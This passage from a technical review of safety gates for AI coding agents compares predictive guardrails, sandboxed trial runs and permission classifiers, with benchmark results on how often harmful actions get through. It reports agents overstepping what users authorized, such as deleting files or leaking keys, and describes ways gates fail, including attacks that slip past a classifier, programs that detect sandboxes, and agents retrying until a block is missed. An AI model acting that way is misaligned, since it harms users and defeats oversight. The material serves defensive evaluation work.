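Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard live with a GPT-5.1 agent and simulated tools, on 48 harmful and 52 harmless cases.

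| Gate | Harmful cases kept safe, of 48 | Harmless cases completed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard let 13 of the 48 harmful cases through. TS-Guard did almost as well, although it mainly assesses the current action without predicting what follows, so most of the protection in this test did not require a forecast. On one benchmark, prediction mainly reduced false alarms. When Lin and colleagues removed the prediction step from DreamGuard, the share of unsafe sessions it caught fell only from 77.2% to 76.1%, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

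Most of this evidence comes from agents that use desktop programs, phones or simulated tools, and it applies only partly to coding. A tap on a phone usually has one visible result, which the button's label often describes, but a shell command often gives no such clue to its effects. A coding agent can use the same loop of forecasts and revisions, but the miss rates and false-block rates would have to be measured again.

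### Advice or enforcement

These tests measure whole systems, so they don't show whether the forecasts or some other part of the gate made the agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to find out by varying how much influence the forecasts had. They compared three settings:

- No prediction: The agent chooses its actions without a forecast.
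- Advisory: The agent may ask for a forecast of an action's risks, and then decides for itself what to do.
- Enforced: A gate obtains a forecast before an action runs, blocks the action if the predicted risk is too high and asks the agent to revise it.

All three settings kept the environment's ordinary permissions and restrictions. The predictor followed SafePred's method and by default used the same model as the agent. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style workflows, such as filing a report, that limits which tools and data the agent may use and which recipients it may send to. Its safety score starts at 100 and subtracts penalties for violations, so it doesn't measure the share of harmful actions that the gate blocked.

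| Agent model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advisory | Safety, enforced | Completion, no prediction | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforcement raised the safety score for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, which is the best evidence in the study for predictive gates. Completion barely changed for Gemini but fell by 8.4 points for GLM. Advice without enforcement had no consistent effect. The smallest differences may be noise, because the study's three baselines for the Qwen agent without predictions range from 76.8 to 78.8.

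Enforcement was less successful on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. The share of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three models.

Enforcement also increased the average number of tokens used per digital task from about 135,000 without predictions to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. Household tasks used 3.2 times as many tokens with enforcement as without predictions. Many of the extra tokens came from resending the history and policies to the predictor for each check, and from the agent's revisions.

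Zhao and colleagues also tried other predictors for the Qwen agent. With enforcement, Gemini-3.7-Flash raised the agent's safety score by 2.7 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised it by 3.7, compared with 8.3 when Qwen checked its own proposals. Predictors from other developers helped less than self-checking here, but these totals don't show which errors the models shared.

An agent may still fail to find a safe way to finish a task after a check blocks its unsafe action. *The Verifier Tax* reports tests on airline and retail tasks in which a runtime check intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but the agent rarely went on to complete the task safely. Those tests used two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and stronger agents may recover better from a block.

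### When agents misuse the forecast

The results for advice are weak because agents often don't ask for it or don't use it well. In Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks, agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of sessions. They changed their next action after about nine in ten of these forecasts, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was between 0% and 20%.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found a similar problem even when the forecasts were correct. They tested nine vision-language models on games, navigation tasks and robot tasks. The agents could try any action in a simulator, an exact copy of the environment, before taking it. With this option, average success fell for six models, rose by one or two percentage points for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-5 used the simulator in only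 21% of cases, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them and did worse than without it. Requiring every agent to simulate first lowered average success further.

The simulator was accurate, so the problem was how the agents used it. They tried the same actions repeatedly, kept revising their plans or misread the results. In related tests on questions about images, some agents used a simulation to confirm their first guess instead of comparing several possibilities. Newer models may handle simulations better than the ones in this study, several of which date from 2024 or early 2025.

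Zhao and colleagues observed the same habit of seeking confirmation. In one task, an agent had prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The predictor predicted no violation, the agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

Enforcement takes this decision away from the agent, but the gate can still make the same mistake. In a household task, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip. The simulated strip had no working switch, so the attempt failed and the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still on, but the predictor scored the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate therefore allowed the action, which failed the safety check.

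### High accuracy, missed risks

To test the forecasts separately, Zhao and colleagues ran seven predictors on recorded sessions to forecast whether a particular step would be risky. The step was either the proposed action or a later one, up to five steps ahead in digital tasks and two in household tasks. Accuracy was often high while recall (the share of risky steps caught) was low, which can happen when most steps are safe.

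The study plots recall without giving exact values. Several models' recall was lower for steps after the proposed action, even where their accuracy held steady. For Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks, recall at every later step was below its starting value in all four test conditions.

The decline wasn't universal. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to predict environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged a later step directly. Some curves for household tasks also recovered at later steps. Giving a predictor the full policy could improve its recall, but making it forecast each intermediate step didn't always help. For Qwen3.5-27B at the sixth step, forecasting the intermediate steps gave higher accuracy but lower recall than a direct judgement.

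The test is hard for later steps because the predictor must foresee what the agent will choose to do as well as what its actions will cause. It must also get the timing right. If the agent publishes private data at the third step and the predictor warns about the fourth, the scoring counts both a missed risk and a false alarm, although a person might find the warning useful. Judging only the proposed action is easier, but a gate meant to prevent delayed harm needs the longer forecasts, which were less reliable.

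### Safer scores from corrupted forecasts

If an agent is safer because the forecasts are accurate, making them inaccurate should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the enforced setting by altering the predictor's output before it reached the gate and the agent. In one condition, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they reversed the predictor's judgement, so the gate treated safe actions as risky and risky ones as safe. In a third, they replaced the forecast with the observed result of running the action in a separate sandbox.

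| Feedback to the Qwen3.5-27B agent | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a sandbox run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent scored higher on safety with the unrelated explanation than with the real one, but completion fell by 10.5 points. The real explanation helped the agent finish the task, but the agent evidently didn't need to know what was wrong with an action to become safer, so part of the benefit seems to come from interrupting it. However, this condition kept the predictor's original judgement of whether the action was risky, so prediction may still have partly determined which actions the gate stopped.

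A safety score can be misleading on its own. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the agent, the reversed forecast produced a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. Most proposed actions are probably safe, so a gate that reverses the judgement blocks most of them, and the agent does too little to break many rules.

The content of the forecast mattered more for some models than for others. Like Qwen, GLM-5.3-Flash scored higher on safety and lower on completion when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled. Gemini scored lower on both under the same changes. The study did not include a gate that blocked actions at random, at the same rate as the real one. That comparison would have shown more clearly how much of the benefit came from predicting effects and how much came from interrupting the agent.

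The sandbox results were also mixed. Qwen and GLM were no safer with accurate evidence about each action than with the learned forecast, but Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion from 88.2 to 89.7. Each sandbox run tested one action against the available safety checks, so it could not stop the agent from making a harmful choice later in the session.

### The case for looking ahead

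Defenders of predictive gates argue that a check of the current step cannot detect harm that appears only later. Chen and colleagues give an example that could easily happen to a coding agent. While setting up a project, an agent changes the computer's main Python installation to get the code running. The project works, so the change appears successful, but the operating system's package manager and other services that relied on the old version now fail. A gate that waited for the first visible failure would act only after the damage was done, and repairing it may mean reinstalling the system.

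In Lin and colleagues' example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it into a shared folder and several steps later creates a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they disclose the file. The disclosure happens only when the agent creates the link, so a gate that kept a record of the folder's contents could block that step without predicting later ones. An earlier warning could avoid wasted work, but it could also stop an agent that was never going to publish anything.

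Prediction is therefore most useful for actions like the Python change, which do immediate damage but have delayed consequences. To catch these, a predictor needs to identify what depends on the thing the agent is about to change, but doesn't need to predict the agent's next several actions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly cover immediate violations and contain few delayed or cumulative harms, which leaves the strongest argument for predictive gates largely untested.

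## Running the action first in a disposable copy

A gate can run a command in isolation and record its effects instead of predicting them. Caper, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the `make clean` example, works this way. Tests of Caper also compare observed effects with predicted ones.

### From snapshot to verdict

Under Caper, the agent works inside a Docker container with no network access. For each shell command the agent proposes, Caper takes these steps:

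1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container under `strace`, a Linux tool that records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. The agent does not receive the output yet.
3. It reduces this record to a short report of the command's effects.
4. A separate language model, the approver, compares the report with the user's task and returns "allow" or "block", with a reason.
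5. If the verdict is "allow", the container stays as the command left it and the agent receives the output. If it is "block", Caper discards the container, starts a new one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

An allowed command therefore runs only once, and the run that the approver judged is the one whose results the user keeps.

The report is necessary because most of a trace records routine events such as loading program libraries. In Wu and colleagues' main test, the median trace was 62.5 KB and the median report 0.9 KB. The report lists file changes, attempted connections and printed output. For small text files, it shows the changed lines. For output and connections, it also lists what the same process had read beforehand, since the data may have come from there. It records any reading of credentials, even if nothing follows, but never includes their values. If it has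 to omit events, it includes the number omitted.

In one test, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and appeared to check its dependencies. The report showed that the script read `.env`, a file that usually holds passwords and keys, and then tried to connect to outside addresses. The approver blocked the command, although the command's text did not suggest a leak.

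The snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver typically takes another 3.2 seconds.

### Results on SABER

The main test used *SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026), a benchmark of 716 tasks in Docker workspaces. In some tasks, a file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions. Others contain no attack, but the agent may choose a needlessly destructive method, such as resetting a whole database. In the rest, the request sounds reasonable, but a README or a configuration file shows that carrying it out would do damage. Fixed rules check for harmful commands and changes. A language model can add violations that the rules missed, but it cannot remove any that they found.

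Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without a gate. Even the safest, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of its runs, not counting those in which it failed to do the task or refused unnecessarily. The average harm rate across models was 70.1% with malicious instructions and 68.3% with no attacker. The average was highest, at 82.5%, when the agent had to notice a warning in the workspace.

Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. They compared Caper with six other systems:

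- CARE, a rule-based command checker
- three language models that judge proposed actions: TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard
- Claude Code's automatic mode
- YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent what each command changed

| Gate | Ended in harm | Completed safely | Declined or paused before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% |
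| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% |

The other four systems had harm rates between 15.0% and 18.8%. In the most controlled comparison, replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper lowered harm from 14.8% to 10.0% with the same agent and approver model. Caper also reduced the share of tasks completed safely from 57.4% to 48.6%. Part of that drop may be desirable, because stopping is the right response to some SABER tasks.

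Two choices by Wu and colleagues affect these figures. First, they corrected SABER's grading rules after finding false alarms, such as a rule that counted writing a script as running it. Under the original rules, Caper's harm rate is 9.0%, still below the 16.0% for the best of the six other systems. Second, they counted only tasks that received a final verdict under every system. Judging from the published percentages, this left 580 of the 682 tasks, 39 of which ended in harm with Caper. Only 47 of the 84 tasks about destroying files remained, so the results are less informative about file destruction.

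### Predicted effects against observed effects

Wu and colleagues built another benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, to test whether a gate can distinguish a harmful command from a harmless one that looks the same, which SABER doesn't show. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks asks the agent to run a tool that does a routine job, such as building or deploying a project, but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The tool may be a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program without its source code. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, in which the tool does only the routine job.

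The researchers gave the same approver model, gpt-5.6-luna, different evidence about each command.

| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command and conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Harm occurred in 4 tasks with predicted effects and 8 with observed effects. Each task ran only once, so this difference could easily be chance. False blocks affected 63 twins with predictions and 1 with observations, a difference far too large to be chance.

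To make its predictions, gpt-5.6-luna read each command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep. It could not read compiled programs, and the approver blocked all 24 twins that used one. The approver also blocked 39 of the 78 twins whose code the predictor could read. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. The approver is instructed to consider uncertainty in the evidence, so it often blocks a command when the prediction is uncertain, which stops harmless commands as well as harmful ones. A record of what the command did removes much of this uncertainty.

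The experiment measured the approver's decisions, not the accuracy of the forecasts. A better predictor, or an approver with different instructions, might block fewer of the twins with readable code. For the compiled programs, the predictor would need some way to analyse the binary.

The benefit of observing effects also depends on the approver model. With a weaker approver, observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but 34 dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 26 when the approver had only the command and conversation. Removing the changed lines from the report raised the number of harmful overwrites from 3 to 10, because an overwritten file then appeared only as a file whose size had changed.

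More context did not always help. When the approver received the effects report and the command but not the conversation, only 1% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked no twins. The conversation may have supplied reasons to approve a harmful effect. However, no request in YoloFS-Ext permits the damage, so ignoring the request does not make the approver less accurate there. A real user may want the agent to delete a directory, and the gate cannot distinguish that from unwanted damage without the request.

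### Showing the effects to the agent

With YoloFS, the agent makes the first judgement. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026) designed it after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, the loss was partly or wholly permanent.

YoloFS keeps an agent's changes in a staging area, separate from the real files, until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a summary of what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, one script copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but treated it as normal for a deployment. The user could still have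 rejected the changes in all three.

The agent did less well on the 102 dangerous tasks in YoloFS-Ext. It returned to an earlier state in 66 of them, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It never did so in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The overall harm rate was 35.3%, compared with 7.8% for Caper. Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent must judge the changes before they become final.

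The comparison doesn't fully establish that conclusion. Caper's approver was a different model from the agent and may have been better at judging effects. The test also left out the user's final review, YoloFS's last safeguard.

Staging files does not prevent disclosures, because once an agent has read a private key, discarding the staged files does not undo that. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before a command opens a sensitive file. Caper lets the command read the file but withholds the output until the approver has decided, so the agent never receives a secret printed by a blocked command.

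### Effects that can wait

Trial execution works only for effects that the system can hold back. *hS* (Liargkovas, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes these effects from others, but its purpose is to make shell scripts faster. It uses speculative execution, running later commands before earlier ones have finished. hS runs each later command in a private view of the file system and records what the command reads and writes. If an earlier command then changes something the later one has read, hS discards the later command's results and runs it again. Otherwise, it copies the results into the real file system.

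On 49 real scripts, hS was on average 2.6 times as fast as ordinary Bash, and its output matched Bash's in every comparison. It needed no command specifications because it observes each program's behaviour. A gate could also use the record of which files a command read to detect that a trial was out of date because another process had changed one of them while the approver was deciding.

hS can defer changes to files, directories and the shell's own variables. It cannot defer network traffic, signals or messages between processes, so it blocks them and later runs the command normally, outside the private view. This is reasonable for a script that the user has already decided to run. A gate has no such fallback, because it has yet to decide whether the command should run at all.

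The program around an agent can delay some outgoing actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies local changes to a shadow copy and holds messages and other external requests in an outbox until it has checked the task as a whole. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarize it and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step is ordinary, but together they could leak the key. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in a test that its designers built. An outbox works for messages that need no reply, but not for requests whose answers the agent needs to choose its next step.

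A database transaction is a group of changes that the database either commits together or discards, so a command's changes can be checked before they become permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that runs the agent's command inside an open transaction and compares the changes with a list that the application approved beforehand. In the paper's example, the application has approved marking an invoice as paid, but a trigger (code that the database runs automatically) also adds a notification. The notification is not on the list, so EffectMatch discards both changes.

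EffectMatch's check is stricter than Caper's. It does not start unless it can observe or block every way the command could make lasting changes, and it compares the results exactly instead of using a language model to judge them. On twelve business tasks, it committed all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 whose results differed from the approved ones. But the application must specify the exact result in advance, which is much easier for an invoice than for a bug fix.

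### Why a trial run is not a proof

A trial in a disposable copy records at most the effects of one run, whereas a static bound includes every effect the action could have from that state. A trial that shows only permitted effects therefore doesn't prove that the action is harmless.

Caper keeps the result of the trial instead of running the action again, which makes differences between runs less serious. If a script deletes a randomly chosen directory and the trial deleted `build/`, it no longer matters that another run might have deleted `src/`.

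A command that looks harmless in the trial can also leave behind something that acts later. For example, it might edit a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically at points such as before a commit. The trial shows the edit but not what the hook will do. Caper's approver has instructions to look for such delayed behaviour, and it will check any later command from the agent that triggers the hook, but it won't check a commit that the user makes by hand.

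A program may also behave differently in the sandbox than it does later on the real machine. A malicious program may detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, or wait until a certain date to act. Neither SABER nor YoloFS-Ext includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in this way. Non-malicious programs can also behave differently. For example, an installer that cannot download a package in the sandbox may stop before a step that would overwrite the user's settings.

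Giving the container network access makes the trial more realistic, but it lets some effects reach outside the container. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing only selected sites, such as those that distribute software packages, because whatever the command downloads stays in the container and rollback deletes it. But the request itself still leaves the machine, and its web address can contain a stolen key.

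The copy must also include everything the command can reach. In the reported loss of 48,000 files, the agent's script followed links out of the directory it was supposed to delete. A trial in a full copy of the project would have shown deletions far outside that directory. If the gate had copied only the directory, the links might have led nowhere, making the script look harmless, or they might have led to the original files, which the trial would then have deleted.

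### Actions that a trial cannot settle

Zhang and colleagues sort the systems that an agent can change into three classes, according to when a check is possible.

| Class | What a gate can do | When it learns the full result |
|---|---|---|
| Promotable | Hold the change, inspect it, then commit or discard it | Before the change is final |
| Mediated | Build the request itself from the approved result and prevent duplicates | After sending the request |
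| Opaque | Restrict the request and examine whatever evidence is available | After sending the request, if at all |

File changes in a container and transactions in a database are promotable, meaning they can be tried first and then made permanent. So are drafts in online services that let a user publish them later. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that cover both local and remote state, so that one rollback can undo a new file and its entry in a database. This requires a way to save and restore the remote service's state.

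Many of a coding agent's most consequential actions can't be tried in a copy and then promoted to the real system. Depending on the service, these may include pushing code to a shared repository, publishing a package, sending an email or shutting down a cloud server. A trial with the network off can show where the request would go and which files the program read first, but not what the server would do with it. The gate must decide before the request leaves, so it has to rely on prediction, proof or a person. Static analysis might prove that a script contacts only one approved server, and a learned model might predict the server's response, but neither can guarantee what happens on a server the gate doesn't control.

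Some local commands are also poor candidates for a trial. The hS team lists programs that produce time-dependent results, use graphics processors or coordinate through lock files. Trials can be slow too. hS took three to seven times as long as Bash on artificial workloads that wrote very large files or thousands of small ones.

The benchmarks contain little evidence about actions on remote systems. SABER simulates network services, and Hu and colleagues note that its containers do not fully reproduce cloud permissions or long-running services. Caper's 6.7% harm rate therefore mostly reflects damage that a rollback can undo, and is weak evidence about commands such as one that deletes a production server.

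## Measuring how often harm gets through

To estimate a gate's false-negative rate, evaluators collect actions they consider harmful, run the gate on each one and count how many it allows. The result depends on which actions they collect and how they define harm, as well as the gate itself. Published false-negative rates for Claude Code's automatic mode range from about 6% to 81%.

### How automatic mode decides

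By 12 November 2026, automatic mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Anthropic explains that file edits inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later through version control.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a language model answers yes or no on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

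The classifier's instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or turning off logging. Under these instructions, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool outputs from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot talk it into approving an action. Including the explanations and outputs made the classifier less accurate in Anthropic's tests. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

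### Where the 17% comes from

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The second stage removes most false blocks, but it also allows some harmful actions that the first stage would have stopped.

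A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about 9 misses, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. An employee's refusal is a good label because the person who made the request is judging whether the action went too far. But the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

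Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. A gate usually does better on cases used to tune it than on new ones, which is another reason the 17% may be too low.

The miss rate on synthetic leaks was lower, probably because those cases are clearer. Sending a password to an unknown website is wrong under almost any request, but whether an action is overeager depends on what the user meant.

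### Why an outside test found 81%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested automatic mode on requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old Git branches, cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, restart services or delete stored files. For each request, the benchmark lists the targets the agent may change, and the workspace also contains similar targets the agent must leave alone.

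In these tests, the agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were harmful under the benchmark's rules. Automatic mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81.0%. It also blocked 19.8% of the harmless changes. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never checks. File edits inside the project accounted for 51 of the 142 harmful changes, and automatic mode allowed all of them. The classifier checked the other 91 and missed 64 (70.3%). The benchmark makes file edits unusually dangerous because it represents cloud storage with a file in the project, so editing that file counts as deleting stored data. Editing a local file would not normally delete anything from a real storage service, but Ji and colleagues point out that some infrastructure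 tools do keep their state in project files.

Labelling mistakes explain little of the gap. Claude Opus labelled the actions using the lists of permitted targets, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. A more serious problem is that the classifier may not have had enough information to identify the forbidden targets.

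In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 harmful actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. For 132 of the 143 harmful actions, the rule that made the action harmful appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. For example, one request was to delete old files linked to certain tickets. It didn't specify whose files, but the benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own.

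Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again. The miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex, so most of the original misses happened because the gate did not have the full policy. Those misses still count when estimating damage, because a colleague whose files disappear is harmed whether or not the user stated the rule, but they are weaker evidence about how well a classifier applies the rules it has. However, Claude Code's classifier has instructions to treat the agent's own choices as unauthorized, so it arguably should have blocked many of these actions even without the added rules.

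Repeating the test also changed the result. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 harmful actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A single run could have given a miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%.

Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as Claude Code's classifier. It missed only 1 of the 24 harmful actions because it refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134, so counting only the missed actions would have made the change look much better than it was.

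### Later figures from Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from several new tests. In the study with paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and its miss rate did not rise as sessions got longer. Anthropic had chosen clearly dangerous commands, which were probably easier to recognize than real overeager actions.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get constructed attacks past the classifier. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never received. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything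 Claude would do unprompted.

The table below shows how much the results for this one product vary. The classifier also changed between tests, so not all of the variation comes from the cases.

| Harmful actions tested | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues, all changes | 142 | 81% |
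| AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues, changes the classifier checked | 91 | 70% |
| AmPermBench, Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 54% |
| The same actions with all the rules stated | 24 | 8% |

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in automatic mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure what share of harmful actions each mode missed. Users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain part of the difference.

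### Actions and whole tasks

A gate judges single actions, but a user cares whether the whole task ends in harm. The rate of harm per task can differ widely from the gate's miss rate per action because an agent may try again after a block. If a gate misses 17% of harmful actions and an agent makes three harmful attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. This assumes the gate's errors are independent. If the agent makes nearly the same attempt each time, the gate will probably block them all, but an agent that keeps changing its approach may eventually find something the gate misses.

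Results per task also depend on how often the agent attempts harm. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended in a forbidden change, compared with 54 of Codex's, partly because Claude Code proposed far fewer forbidden actions. When the requests stated all the rules, none of the agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, so those runs couldn't be used to measure the gates' miss rates.

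Wu and colleagues found that 14.8% of all SABER tasks ended in harm with automatic mode, compared with 19.7% without any gate. This harm rate per task isn't comparable to Anthropic's similar figure of 17%, which is a miss rate per action. They also used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their result doesn't describe Anthropic's own version of automatic mode.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) measured both actions and tasks for agents that operate desktop programs. Its action test contains 324 proposed actions, which people labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The labellers had only the information that the guard would receive, which avoids the problem of unstated rules. The best guard, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly.

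That average depends on the mix of cases. All 49 actions from ordinary tasks were harmless, and the guard was right on every one. It was right on only 50% of the 58 actions from tasks with a hidden danger. In one such task, the user asks the agent to publish a project's changes, but the project folder contains a file with a secret key that would leak if the agent published everything.

Two other guards, both based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled only 48% and 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe. A guard also blocks actions it labels unrelated, so the remaining 52% and 79% are not miss rates. The best guard's published scores imply that it allowed at most about 25 of the 128 unsafe actions, or roughly a fifth.

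It did much worse on whole tasks. Without a guard, an agent finished all 45 of the tasks with hidden dangers, 17 of them unsafely. With the best guard, 15 still ended unsafely. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. Newer models may do better, but a guard that stops at least four fifths of the unsafe actions in one test can still prevent very few unsafe outcomes in another.

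### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, or proportion of actions that are harmful, is then one in a thousand. If the gate misses 17% of harmful actions, it lets 1.7 through on average and blocks 8.3. If it also blocks 1% of the 9,990 harmless actions, it stops about 100 of them, so only about 8% of its roughly 108 blocks are correct.

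| Gate | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 10 | 0 | no blocks | 99.9% |
| 17% misses, 1% false blocks | 1.7 | 100 | 8% | 99.0% |
| 17% misses, 0.4% false blocks | 1.7 | 40 | 17% | 99.6% |
| 6.6% misses, 8.5% false blocks | 0.7 | 849 | 1% | 91.5% |

The last two rows use Anthropic's figures for both stages and for the first stage alone. At this base rate, the second stage avoids about 800 false blocks but lets through about one more harmful action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful action is. A false block usually means the agent has to retry, so even a gate whose blocks are mostly mistakes can be useful.

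The one-in-a-thousand rate is an illustration. In AmPermBench, 56% of the attempted changes were harmful, and 27 of automatic mode's 49 blocks were correct. The classifier had a much higher false-block rate there than on Anthropic's traffic, but a larger share of its blocks were correct because harmful actions were more common. A user who judged a gate by how often its blocks seemed justified would therefore be measuring how common harmful actions are more than how accurate the gate is.

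Labelling errors also distort the miss rate more when harm is rare. Suppose a language model labels the 10,000 actions and recognizes all 10 harmful ones, but mistakenly labels 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. About 110 actions are then labelled harmful, and about 100 of them are harmless. A perfect gate would allow those 100, so its measured miss rate would be about 91%. Evaluators therefore need to check every action labelled harmful before calculating a miss rate from real traffic.

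Random sampling also requires a lot of labeling. If one action in a thousand is harmful, evaluators would have to label about 52,000 actions to find as many harmful ones as Anthropic's set contains. Harmless actions are much easier to collect. *SWE-BENIGN*, a dataset for measuring false blocks, contains 4,000 real harmless actions from Claude Code sessions. Evaluators can therefore measure the false-block rate on typical work far more precisely than the miss rate, which they usually have to measure on selected or invented cases.

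### What zero misses can show

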